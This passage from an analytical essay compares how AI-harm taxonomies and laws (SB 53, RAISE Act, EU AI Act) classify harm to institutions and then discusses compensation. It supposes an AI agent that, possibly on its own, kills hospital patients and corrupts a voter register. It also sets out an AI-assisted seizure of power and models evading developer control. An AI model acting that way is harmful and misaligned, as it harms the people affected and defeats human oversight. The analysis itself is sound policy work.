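
Next, software takes over decisions from officials. Hartzog and Silbey imagine a taxpayer who learns that a new AI system has calculated that she owes $100,000, when no official knows how it reached the figure. She cannot contest the reasons because nobody can tell her what they are, and other taxpayers cannot tell what the rule is. Replacing officials also removes people who might have refused to comply. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who did not pass on a false warning of American missiles in 1983.

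In the third step, people deal with and trust one another less. Hartzog and Silbey cite a study of workers who had received "workslop" from colleagues, meaning poor AI-generated work that they then had to sort out. Of these workers, 42% came to see the sender as less trustworthy. Eventually, on this account, the institution can no longer adapt, people stop believing in it, and it fails.

Some evidence supports the early steps. Besides the workslop study, Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which office workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI, though people don't always judge their own effort well. They also cite reports that an AI system at the US Food and Drug Administration made up studies.

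The last step of the argument is conjecture. The argument's main example of an institution in decline is the American government under DOGE, a cost-cutting body that used AI to analyse federal data and monitor employees. But political leaders had decided to cut the agencies, and it is hard to tell how much of the damage would have happened without AI.

AI can also overload an organisation that does not use it. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, working draft, March 2026) describes government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, comments and complaints, officials turn these into decisions, and citizens respond. The effort of writing a comment used to keep the number within what officials could read. AI removes most of that effort, so officials can receive more comments than they can read.

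Suppose an agency's staff can read 50,000 comments on a proposed rule. If 10,000 people each use AI to send 20 different comments, the agency receives 200,000, and three quarters of them go unread. No single sender causes this, since the other 199,980 comments would overwhelm the staff anyway. Every comment may be honest and polite, so making the AI models safer would not help. The agency might respond by charging a fee or requiring a complicated form, which would mostly keep out people with little money or time. It could use AI to sort the comments, but then sorting errors would affect whose comments officials read.

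Attackers have already partly disrupted the work of election offices, though with little help from AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local election offices so many requests for records that Maricopa County in Arizona had to take staff away from running elections. In January 2024, before New Hampshire's primary, an estimated 25,000 voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Investigators in several states had to trace the calls, which cost far more than making them. The primary still went ahead, and Biden won it easily. These cases show that an attacker can create a lot of extra work for election officials, but not that an election has failed as a result.

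Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also worry that AI may affect what citizens believe before they send anything to the government. If millions of people draft their arguments with a few similar models, public debate may contain fewer ideas. Chatbots that remember their users and agree with them may also make each user's opinions harder to change. In one experiment their draft cites, people who wrote with an opinionated language model shifted their stated views towards the model's, but it is uncertain how such shifts in individuals would affect a whole country's politics. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that earlier fears about online "filter bubbles" were overstated, and that a well-designed assistant could reduce polarisation by explaining opposing views.

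*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) considers what happens if institutions stop needing people. It argues that people keep economies and governments roughly in line with their interests partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work. For example, a government that relies on income tax has reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies, it would have less reason to do so. Some oil states may be a partial precedent, although scholars disagree about how far oil explains their politics.

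Kulveit and colleagues argue that failures would spread from one system to another. Companies that replaced workers with AI would become richer and could use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which would let them replace more workers. Eventually, people might be unable to affect what governments and markets do, or even to meet their basic needs.

The starting point is well supported. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of the economy. The later steps are predictions that hold only if AI replaces human labour very widely and attempts to stop the process fail.

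Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that Kulveit and colleagues underestimate resistance. Their scenario contains many feedback effects that make things worse and hardly any that slow the process, whereas people have often organised against new technologies. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect the growing economic power of companies using AI to weaken it.

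If Jedlička is right, a smooth slide into powerlessness is less likely. But Jedlička also expects the resistance to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before AI is capable of what people fear. Conflict over AI could then damage institutions, in addition to any damage from its use.

### Three test cases

Jedlička recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's point that customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail can start a bank run that makes it fail. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $10 billion. It has $1 billion in cash and loans that will bring in $9.5 billion if it waits for borrowers to repay, so it can cover its debts. Then an AI-generated recording of its chief executive admitting to huge losses prompts all its depositors to withdraw their money at once. The bank has to sell its loans at 80% of their value, for $7.6 billion, and ends up $1.4 billion short.

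Depositors who try to withdraw their money too late in a bank run are identifiable parties, and the bank's records show exactly what each of them lost. The run also becomes an institutional harm if people stop relying on sound banks. If a deposit insurer repays every customer within a week and savers elsewhere carry on as before, the insurer has dealt with nearly all of the harm to depositors, and there was little institutional harm to begin with. But if those savers keep their money in cash for the next five years, the institutional harm continues even though every depositor has been repaid.

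This case also shows the limits of the distinction between harm to institutions and harm to identifiable parties. Banking matters mainly because people rely on it for loans, wages and safe savings, so most of the lasting damage would eventually reach particular people, such as the owner of a small firm who cannot borrow. Anyone adding up the harm would have to avoid counting it twice.

An AI-assisted seizure of power can do catastrophic harm to institutions while causing almost no aggregate harm, at least at first. A defence minister might spend several years replacing soldiers and police with AI systems that obey only him, then dissolve parliament one Sunday evening. Even if nobody dies, the shops open on Monday, and he keeps paying the members of parliament their salaries, citizens can no longer remove their government and have no lawful way to regain that power.

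Such a takeover is conjecture, but it would work mainly by replacing people who could refuse orders with AI systems built to obey one person. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, even abusive governments have always depended on human cooperation. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, they failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building.

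Someone who thinks that all harm is harm to persons can describe this case well too. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere in his life at will, even if they never do. On this view, the minister harms every citizen on Sunday evening, including those who like him. But a court could not free one citizen from his power and leave the others under it, except perhaps by helping that one emigrate. Each citizen's freedom depends on the same constitution, so this description supports the irreducibility argument as much as it challenges it.

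A power grid failure can do both kinds of harm at once. Suppose an AI system that balances supply and demand makes an error and cuts off power to a whole region for nine days in January. Patients who depend on machines at home die, pipes burst, and factories lose production, all of which are harms to identifiable parties. The outage also harms public order because courts close, police radios run out of power, and people start to doubt that anyone will enforce the law.

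The size of a power cut does not determine how much public order suffers. During New York's blackout of July 1977, which lasted about a day, people looted or damaged some 1,600 shops, and the police made more than 3,000 arrests. In August 2003, a software fault contributed to a much larger blackout that cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. New York lost power again, but the city stayed mostly calm.

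A shopkeeper who lost her stock to looters in 1977 was an identifiable party, even though a breakdown of public order caused her loss. Her insurer might have repaid her in full. But if she and her neighbours kept steel shutters over their windows for years because they no longer thought the street was safe at night, the payment had not restored the public order they had relied on.

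## How taxonomies and statutes classify AI harms

Researchers have produced dozens of taxonomies of AI harms, many of which have no category for victims. Whether a taxonomy includes damage to an election depends on who or what counts as a victim. Lawmakers face the same choice about victims when they define the harms a statute covers.

### Classifying risks by cause and topic

The largest collection is the AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT compiled from existing taxonomies. For *The AI Risk Repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues searched academic databases, asked experts what was missing, followed up references, and recorded each risk as its source presented it. They then took an existing classification that fitted fairly well and revised it until it covered every risk. They began with 43 documents, and by March 2025 they had 65, which contained 1,612 risks. The MIT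 AI Risk Repository announced nine more frameworks that December in its *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues give the latest count in *The AI risk repository* (2026) as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

The researchers classify each risk under two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system goes into use. The domain taxonomy sorts risks by topic into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as fraud or environmental harm. Neither taxonomy records who suffers the harm.

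As a result, the attacks on the hospitals and the register in the example both belong under cyberattacks and mass harm, because the same agent used much the same methods for each. If the agent was acting on its own, both attacks could instead go under AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. A researcher looking for harms to elections would have to read the individual entries.

A few subdomains do describe damage to shared institutions. In the 2025 version, the subdomain on misinformation that weakens social cohesion and political processes contained only 1% of the risks, and those on the concentration of power and failures of governance contained 4% each. These percentages measure how often people who write taxonomies mention a risk, and they don't indicate how likely or serious it is.

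The Repository does not cover remedies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs it, has a separate database of mitigations, such as technical controls and transparency measures, but these are meant to reduce risk and do not help determine a victim's compensation. The Initiative's Incident Tracker classifies real incidents by type of harm, severity and the people affected.

Its researchers have also worked with the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes how they matched over 1,000 laws, policies and similar documents to taxonomies of risks, actors and industries. Such a map can show that a law mentions elections, but finding out whether the law offers any remedy for a damaged election still requires reading it.

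### Taxonomies that include the victim

CSET's own earlier framework starts with the victim. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023), Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase identified the information analysts need to compare AI incidents. They define AI harm as requiring an entity that suffers it and a direct link between the harm and an AI system's behaviour. These conditions are close to those for an identifiable party, although a court need not be able to name the entity.

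*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) compares nine taxonomies, including the CSET framework. It describes CSET as separating tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that might happen, and as covering political harm as well as harm to bodies and property. An analyst could therefore record a ruined election as an intangible harm, but would first have to decide which entity had suffered it, and might reasonably choose the electoral commission, the voters or the country. The framework is designed for recording harm and does not cover remedies.

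Abercrombie and colleagues built a taxonomy from reported cases. More than 25 volunteers, including journalists, lawyers and computer scientists, drew on over 1,500 incidents and issues in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of cases involving AI, algorithms and automation. They also consulted earlier taxonomies, human rights charters and outside experts. The resulting taxonomy has nine types of harm, divided into 69 specific harms.

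The taxonomy defines harm as damage to third parties, which can include society. Under political and economic harm, it lists electoral interference, loss of trust in institutions and concentration of power. Under human rights, it lists loss of the right to free elections, which harms each person who loses that right. An annotator can therefore record the same botched election under both categories, as a harm to individual voters and as a harm to the electoral system.

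The definitions suit some attacks on elections better than others. Abercrombie and colleagues define electoral interference as generating false or misleading information that may mislead voters or undermine trust in elections. The calls in New Hampshire that imitated President Biden's voice easily fit this definition. An AI agent that quietly deletes names from a voter register does not mislead voters in the usual sense, and nobody's trust will fall until someone notices, even though the deletions have already made the election a less reliable measure of whom the voters want.

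Elsewhere, a harm seems to change category when it has many victims. Abercrombie and colleagues distinguish the deterioration of a person's health from damage to public health, which they describe as harm to groups or communities. They expect public health to be damaged whenever enough people's health deteriorates. But if a million people develop a bad cough, each of them is still identifiable, at least in principle. Their illness is an aggregate harm unless it also damages something shared, such as the public's ability to rely on medical advice.

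Annotators mark a harm as actual only if the sources explicitly state that it has occurred. Otherwise they can mark it as potential if the sources suggest it is reasonably likely. In the hospital-and-register example, newspapers would report the deaths within hours. If a court took eight months to decide whether the missing names had changed the result, an annotator might have to leave the harm to the election marked as potential for that long.

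Abercrombie and colleagues do not classify remedies. They hope that a clear vocabulary will help people report harms and help regulators decide what to investigate first.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) has the longest list of possible victims. It classifies harms and victims separately, with at least 66 types of harm and seven classes of victim. The victims include animals, oceans, power lines and languages, as well as people and companies. Public institutions (government bodies, agencies and courts) belong to one class, and democratic and civic norms, including the practice of voting, belong to another.

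The $50 million that an electoral commission spends on rebuilding the voter register is a loss to a public institution, while the unreliable vote is a harm to a civic norm. Of the taxonomies compared here, only Khan and Prithula's assigns the two harms to different victims.

Khan and Prithula tested their list of harms by checking that it could accommodate the AIAAIC cases, an earlier list of systemic risks, and the disasters in 16 works of science fiction. They also found that removing any category would make some morally important harms impossible to describe. This resembles the irreducibility argument but supports a weaker conclusion, because a category can be indispensable for describing a harm even if the harm consists entirely of losses to persons. For example, it would be hard to explain what happened to depositors in a bank run without the idea of a bank run.

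Khan and Prithula also rated how strongly 11 ethical theories condemn each category of harm, apparently on a scale from 0 to 3. Social, cultural and political harm averaged 2.73, second only to physical harm to people, at 2.91. They report that the average for every category is statistically significant. However, the test seems to compare each average with zero, and they gave every category a score of at least 1 under every theory, so a significant result was almost certain. The ratings are better read as two researchers' interpretation of the theories.

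Khan and Prithula's taxonomy is more relevant to remedies than the others because it ranks its categories by how irreversible the harm is. Environmental harm ranks as the most irreversible and financial harm as the least, since restitution, insurance or a new job can reverse most financial losses. Social, cultural and political harm ranks sixth of the 11, with a note that institutions may take decades to rebuild. The same table gives durations, but these entries seem misaligned, since the one beside political harm describes injuries and chronic illness.

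They also write that irreversible harm removes the possibility of "repair or compensation", which treats two different remedies as one. Nobody can reverse a death, but a court can order a developer to replace the wages a dead parent would have earned. And some reversible harms are hard to compensate. The commission can restore a deleted name to the register in seconds, but it is unclear what sum would make up for a missed vote.

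### Taxonomies of harm to society

Other researchers start with harms large enough to affect a whole society or economy. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviews academic work on what it calls systemic risks from general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. The researchers found 1,781 documents and kept 86 after screening. From a first, rapid reading of these, they drew up 13 categories of risk and 50 sources of risk. They take no position on whether any of the risks is plausible.

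One of the 13 categories is democracy, which covers the erosion of democratic processes and of public trust in institutions, and so includes the damaged election. Another is large-scale discrimination, which may consist entirely of harm to identifiable people. "Systemic" therefore describes the scale of a harm at least as much as who or what is harmed. No category covers deaths as such, so the hospital attack would fall under security or loss of control, depending on its cause.

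Uuk and colleagues observe that systemic risks are usually gradual and cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident. An attack on an electoral register just before a vote is an exception. They propose no compensation scheme, but they think companies that provide AI should bear responsibility for its potential harm to society.

*Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), is also about gradual harm. Its typology draws on earlier research, including Smuha's, and on a reading of EU law. It includes informational risks, which affect how reliable the available information is, cognitive risks, which affect how people interpret it, and behavioural risks, which affect what they choose to do.

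One of Kommerskollegium's examples is a social media user who pauses on a video about weight loss and then sees more and more extreme ones. Each video may be lawful, and none does much harm by itself. Kommerskollegium argues that when millions of people have experiences like this over several years, the effects on society can be large even if no individual could prove an injury. It cites a political mobilisation experiment on 61 million Facebook users, published in 2012, as evidence that algorithms can influence behaviour on a large scale. It accepts that researchers still disagree about how much "filter bubbles" matter.

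Many of these examples look like aggregate harm. If shopping recommendations lead a million people into debt, each of them has lost their own money. Epistemic fragmentation, as Kommerskollegium describes it, is a better example of institutional harm because nobody can restore a shared standard of evidence just for themselves. It happens when groups no longer share any sources or standards of evidence, so they cannot settle a disagreement about trade policy even by looking at the figures.

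Kommerskollegium's typology concerns harm to society, but it fits the corrupted register poorly. It is designed to capture harms that ordinary law misses, through the accumulated effects of mostly lawful products, whereas the agent's attack was a single unlawful act. The typology may therefore not cover a sudden catastrophe.

Kommerskollegium wants regulators to recognise collective risks explicitly, enforce existing rules more consistently and get better access to companies' data. It does not propose new legislation or compensation. Heidi Lund, who wrote the analysis, says in an interview with Kommerskollegium that existing rules mainly apply when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual.

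### Counting victims in reported incidents

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) counted who suffers harm in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of media reports about AI failures. In March 2025, they downloaded all 962 incidents, with 4,743 related reports. They developed categories of victim as they reviewed each incident's description and list of harmed parties. Two of them labelled the incidents and checked for consistency by labelling some of each other's cases. The public suffered harm in 39% of the incidents, users in 35% and vulnerable people in 34%. An incident could belong to several categories.

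Richards and colleagues use "public" for individuals harmed in the course of ordinary civic life, in activities they cannot avoid, such as walking down a street, crossing a border or taking part in an election. The first figure is therefore not the share of incidents that harmed society. A pedestrian whom a delivery robot knocks over counts as a member of the public, as does a voter whom a faulty system turns away, but the taxonomy has no category for the election itself. The nearest category is organisations, which covers bodies that suffer damage to their finances or reputation.

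The study therefore does not count institutional harm separately, and readers cannot calculate it from these percentages. Some of the roughly 375 incidents that harmed the public may have damaged a shared institution, but others clearly did not. Such damage is also hard to record in the database, because it defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment. An editor who wanted to add a damaged election would probably have to describe it as harm to voters.

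The percentages also don't measure how often AI actually harms each group, because the database relies almost entirely on English-language media and a handful of people have each submitted hundreds of reports. Richards and colleagues note that journalists tend to report what is surprising or controversial. A robot that hits a child in a shopping centre will probably make the news, but a court whose judgments get slightly worse every year may not.

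Richards and colleagues also examined what happened after the incidents. The database's editors had tagged responses to only 48 of them, and 97% of the tagged reports were not official responses by the developer or operator. The study found tentative evidence that organisations got better responses than individual users did. After its chatbot Tay posted racist messages, Microsoft published a blog post about what it would learn, but it opened a formal investigation within a month when another incident harmed an organisation. Harm to an election may well get a worse response than either, because an election has no press office or lawyers of its own.

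### Whether annotators agree

Counts of victims are useful only if different people classify the same incident similarly. Abercrombie and colleagues tested this while developing their taxonomy. Between February and April 2024, their working group made over 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents in nine rounds. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict.

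The group used the results to find unclear definitions and rewrite them. The paper provides a method for measuring agreement but gives no values for alpha, so it does not show that agreement is high. Nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy when the paper was published.

Percentage agreement could be misleading here, because institutional harm is probably rare among reported incidents. Suppose two annotators each label 10 out of 100 incidents as institutional, but only five of these are the same incidents. They agree on 90 incidents, but they would agree on most even if each chose 10 at random. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.45.

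The annotators in this example would report the same total, 10%, while disagreeing about half the cases behind it. Readers who want to know how often AI damages shared institutions would need a separate agreement rate for that category, because annotators may agree easily about deaths but rarely about harm to elections.

### American thresholds

Unlike researchers' taxonomies, statutes are legally binding, so a company that misunderstands a statute may break the law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power.

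SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by counting. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
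- carries out a cyberattack, or does what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Property can be intangible, so a company's ruined data may count towards the $1 billion. A fair election cannot, because it is nobody's property.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines catastrophic risk almost as California's law does. The bill the legislature first passed used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages. Amendments changed the term to catastrophic risk and the threshold to more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damages. Neither state's definition mentions elections, courts or public order.

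The two states' definitions cover only a particular kind of disaster, so they also exclude a lot of harm to persons, some of it very large. The flawed hospital tool in the earlier example caused 20 extra deaths among 10,000 patients. If hospitals used it on 30,000 patients, it would cause 60, which is above the threshold of 50. But these deaths would follow from many separate decisions, so it would be difficult to call them a single incident. The tool, which ranks patients badly, also would not have carried out a cyberattack or escaped anyone's control.

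### The EU's definitions

The EU AI Act includes harm to society in its definition of systemic risk, which Uuk and colleagues adopt. Under this definition, a systemic risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models are widely used or because they harm, or could foreseeably harm, people's health, safety or basic rights, public security, or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that other companies build on those models.

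The definition does not specify a number of deaths or a sum of money. One of the Act's recitals includes negative effects on democratic processes among its examples of systemic risks. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create obligations by themselves.

For harm that has already happened, the Act uses a different term, "serious incident". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

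- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to make an event a serious incident, so the hospital attack, with 2,000 deaths, would qualify. The list of qualifying harms does not include harm to society as a whole. An event can therefore cause exactly the kind of harm that the definition of systemic risk describes and still not clearly count as a serious incident.

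The corrupted voter register might count as critical infrastructure, because the EU's definition can include systems that governments need in order to provide essential services. To qualify, though, the disruption must also be irreversible, and the commission could rebuild the register in a few weeks. The lasting damage would be to an election held with the wrong list of voters, and an election is not infrastructure in the ordinary sense.

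The category of fundamental rights is not a perfect fit either. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects voting in European and municipal elections, but the election in the example is probably national. The easiest argument would be that the agent altered voters' personal data, which EU data protection law requires organisations to keep accurate and secure. The incident would then be serious because the agent altered particular people's records, even if everyone's main concern was the election.

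In July 2025, the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. It specifies four systemic risks that signatories must always consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The last covers attempts to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, which the Code says could undermine democratic processes. Democratic processes also appear in a longer list that signatories consult when looking for further risks.

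A company following the Code would probably classify the register attack as a cyberattack or a loss of control, because an agent that deletes names from a database is not manipulating voters. Much as with the MIT Repository, the attack is covered because of how the agent carried it out, and a company could assess that risk in detail without considering how a corrupted register would affect an election.

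The Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections, so Kommerskollegium's claim that collective risks are a blind spot in EU law seems too strong as a description of the wording. Its better point is that EU law deals with these risks only indirectly, through procedures such as risk assessments. The definition gives very little help to an official who has to decide whether society as a whole has suffered enough harm.

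### Classifying the hospital-and-register example

The table classifies each half of the example as if it had happened alone. It assumes that the agent acted without human oversight, ran on a model the law in question covers, and threatened no further harm.

| Taxonomy or law | 2,000 deaths and $20 billion of destroyed property | Corrupted electoral register |
|---|---|---|
| MIT Repository (Slattery and colleagues) | Cyberattacks and mass harm, or AI pursuing its own goals | The same categories |
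| Abercrombie and colleagues | Loss of life, property damage and damage to critical infrastructure | Loss of the right to free elections and of trust in institutions, perhaps also electoral interference |
| Khan and Prithula | Bodily harm to individuals and financial harm to organisations | Harm to the political system, with civic norms as the victim |
| California's SB 53 | Above both thresholds | Below both thresholds |
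| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Above both thresholds | Below both thresholds |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident, and within the scope of systemic risk | Within the scope of systemic risk, but a serious incident only by a less direct argument |

All six taxonomies and laws can classify the deaths. The taxonomies can also classify the attack on the register, though the MIT Repository does so without mentioning the election. The laws differ more than the taxonomies do. The California and New York laws measure harm in deaths and dollars, and only the EU law mentions society as a whole.

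The harm to the register falls far below the American thresholds. Nobody dies, and rebuilding the register costs $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold. Even if rebuilding cost 25 times as much, or $1.25 billion, a court might doubt that money spent on checking names was damage to property.

In the full example, a single attack causes both harms, so it easily qualifies as catastrophic in California. The damage to the election doesn't affect this result, because the attack would qualify just as easily if the agent had left the register alone.

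### The case for countable thresholds

A numerical threshold for deaths is easier to apply than a phrase like "the society as a whole". If an AI agent disables a chemical plant's safety system and 70 people die, the plant's owner, the developer and the state can agree that the toll exceeds a threshold of 50, even if they disagree about whether the model contributed to the deaths. To apply the phrase, they would have to settle what it means before they could discuss the evidence.

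Certainty matters more when a law carries penalties. Companies should be able to tell in advance what the law requires of them, and American courts sometimes strike down penal laws that are too vague for that. Officials can also apply a vague standard selectively. Some people worry that governments will call disinformation a societal harm, and a minister might similarly decide that a chatbot critical of him was damaging democracy. A standard based on a number of deaths, such as 51, would be much harder to misuse in this way.

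Election laws face an additional problem in the United States because they often restrict speech. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. A threshold based on deaths and property damage avoids most of that dispute.

Supporters could add that the worst harms to institutions will often meet a numerical threshold too. For example, a nine-day power cut in January that closes the courts will probably also kill more than 50 people. If so, lawmakers have covered much of the damage to public order without defining it.

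These thresholds still leave room for disagreement, because both states' definitions concern a "material" risk, which a developer has to judge before anyone is harmed, and the statutes do not give a probability at which a risk becomes material. Suppose one expert estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model will cause a disaster with more than 50 deaths, and another estimates 1 in 100,000. The 50-death threshold does not determine whether either chance is material.

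### The case against them

The main objection is that a harm can be catastrophic without killing anyone or destroying any property. If a defence minister used obedient AI systems to dissolve parliament without causing deaths or damage, California's measure would count this as less harmful than a fire in a small warehouse.

The omission could also affect what developers do. Suppose a company has $10 million to spend on reducing risks, and its lawyers advise that the statute covers attacks on hospitals but not attacks that affect only electoral registers. The law gives the company a reason to spend on hospitals first, though it might still protect elections out of conscience or concern for its reputation.

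Lawmakers could try to measure institutional harm in dollars, for example by the cost of holding the election again. At $10 a voter, a new vote would cost $1.2 billion in a country with 120 million voters and $50 million in a country with 5 million. If the threshold for a catastrophe were $1 billion, only the larger country would have suffered one, even though people in both countries would not know who should govern them. The cost of a new vote depends on the number of voters and doesn't measure how badly the attack damaged the election.

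A better option is to base thresholds on how much an attack disrupts voting or access to the courts. A statute could cover any attack that wrongly removes more eligible voters from the rolls than the winner's margin of victory. If an agent removed 80,000 voters and the winner led by 30,000 votes, the attack would qualify, whatever the repairs cost. For courts, a statute could count the days on which people were unable to file a case. These thresholds are about as easy to apply as a number of deaths, and they are much closer to what people rely on elections and courts for.

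They would also have gaps. A developer assessing a risk before a vote can't know the margin, so it would need a different measure, such as the share of registered voters affected. Lawmakers would also have to think of each institution beforehand. A list of elections, courts and banks might miss the case of the defence minister, which involves no ballot tampering or court closure.

This is a reason to keep some broad wording too, at least for a limited purpose. A company that is only required to consider possible effects on society as a whole may do a few weeks of unnecessary work if it misjudges what those words cover. The same mistake could ruin the company if the wording determines whether it pays a large penalty, so in that case it has a much stronger claim to a numerical threshold.

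## What compensation requires

A law can classify the corruption of an electoral register as a catastrophe without offering anyone a remedy for it. The usual remedy in private law is compensation, and economists can express its aim as an equation. Let w be a person's wealth, and let U measure how well off she is, given her wealth and whether she has suffered the harm. Full compensation is the sum C for which:

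U(w + C, harmed) = U(w, unharmed)

The right side describes her life if nothing had happened. The left side describes it after both the harm and the payment.

Suppose a hacked delivery van crushes a woman's parked car. A used car of the same model, age and condition costs $12,000. Finding one takes her ten days, during which she hires a car for $40 a day, and she would want another $100 for the trouble. C is therefore $12,500. We can calculate this without knowing how happy the car made her, because she can replace it, and C cannot be more than the cost of replacing it, including the delay and the trouble.

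### When no sum is enough

For some harms, no value of C solves the equation. Suppose a patient who died in the hospital attack had nobody he wanted to leave money to. If his life at his actual wealth scores 100 and his death scores 0, the right side of the equation is 100, but the left side stays at 0 however large C is, because he cannot use the money. If he had a daughter, he might care about what she inherited, and a large estate might raise the left side to 30, which is still too little. A poor father who would willingly die to get his children out of poverty may be an exception.

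On this scale, the patient lost 100 points, which is a finite loss even though money cannot replace it. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Robert Goodin rejects the idea that some losses are beyond compensation because they are infinitely bad. If life had infinite value, nobody should accept even the slightest risk of death for a lesser benefit, but people sensibly do so whenever they drive to a restaurant.

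Economists put a price on preventing deaths, which they call the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $300 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $3 million to prevent one death on average, so a statistical life is worth $3 million. This figure can help a hospital decide whether to buy a safety system. But none of the 10,000 would agree to die for that sum, because unlike someone who accepts $300 to run the small risk, who will almost certainly survive, they would not live to use the money.

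The compensation required also rises faster than the risk. Suppose that no amount of money could raise the patient's score above 125 while he was alive. If he faced a one in five chance of death, even unlimited money would give him an average score of no more than 0.8 × 125, or 100, the score he already had. No finite sum could compensate him for a risk of that size, although a few hundred dollars might be enough for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

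Goodin takes a related example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser. A woman would pay $5,000 for treatment that cuts her risk of breast cancer from 10% to 5%, which implies that she values a healthy breast at $100,000. For another $5,000, she could buy insurance that would pay her $100,000 if she lost the breast. Zeckhauser thought she might reasonably insure only her medical expenses, because the money would not give her the breast back. A vicar reasoned the same way about a stolen Constable painting, which was worth £100,000 but insured for £2,000. He saw no point in insuring it for its full value, because nobody could have replaced it.

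A court that charges a developer $3 million for each death may therefore give it a sensible incentive to avoid killing people, but the court has not found the value of C for the patients who died.

### Other means or other ends

Even when C exists, it can work in two ways. Goodin's "Theories of Compensation", first published in 1989, separates means-replacing from ends-displacing compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives people another way to pursue the ends they already had, as when someone who has lost a leg receives an artificial one. Ends-displacing compensation gives them something different to enjoy. Goodin's example is sending a bereaved person on a Mediterranean cruise. If the cruise were good enough, it might in theory leave a widower as well off overall as before his wife died, but his life would be good for different reasons.

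The equation treats the two kinds alike because it compares only totals. An economist trying to balance it would choose whichever was cheaper. Goodin thinks this ignores how people organise their lives around particular projects, which they have chosen and which fit together over time. Forcing someone to swap one project for another therefore interferes with his life, even if the new one is just as good. Similarly, a man who sells his neighbour's house without asking wrongs her, even if he gets an excellent price that she would have accepted.

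Actual compensation schemes seem to fit this view. Goodin cites a late-1970s Oxford study of 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Only four or five paid anything for pain or lost abilities, while the others replaced income or covered extra costs. Governments also provide wheelchair ramps and talking books, but no monogamous country lets a blind man marry two wives to make up for his blindness. Some of this may reflect administrative cost as well as principle, since officials can check lost wages much more easily than pain.

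When planning a third London airport, the British government's Roskill Commission asked householders what price would just compensate them for moving away. Eight per cent said that no price would. Goodin doubts that they would have been worse off overall with £5 million in exchange for a £5,000 house. They probably meant that money could not replace the friends they would leave behind. On this reading, some sum would compensate these householders, but only as ends-displacing compensation, which would leave them as well off overall without replacing what they had lost.

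Goodin thinks that someone who has lost something irreplaceable should receive ends-displacing compensation, which is much better than nothing, but that the prospect of paying it does not justify causing the loss. For example, a government should pay a dead soldier's widow, but it should not use the size of her payment to decide whether flak jackets are worth buying.

The objection to ends-displacing compensation is partly an objection to the injury itself. A violinist who loses a finger in an accident has to give up the violin whatever a court decides, but a cash award at least lets her choose what to do next.

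### What the wrongdoer owes

The equation also doesn't specify who pays, so it would balance if a charity gave the car owner $12,500. An economist might still object that the person responsible for the van had paid nothing and so had little reason to improve its security. *Instrumental Theories of Compensation* (Craswell, 2003) explains that economists defend compensatory remedies because they promote efficiency, whereas many philosophers defend them because justice requires a wrongdoer to compensate the victim.

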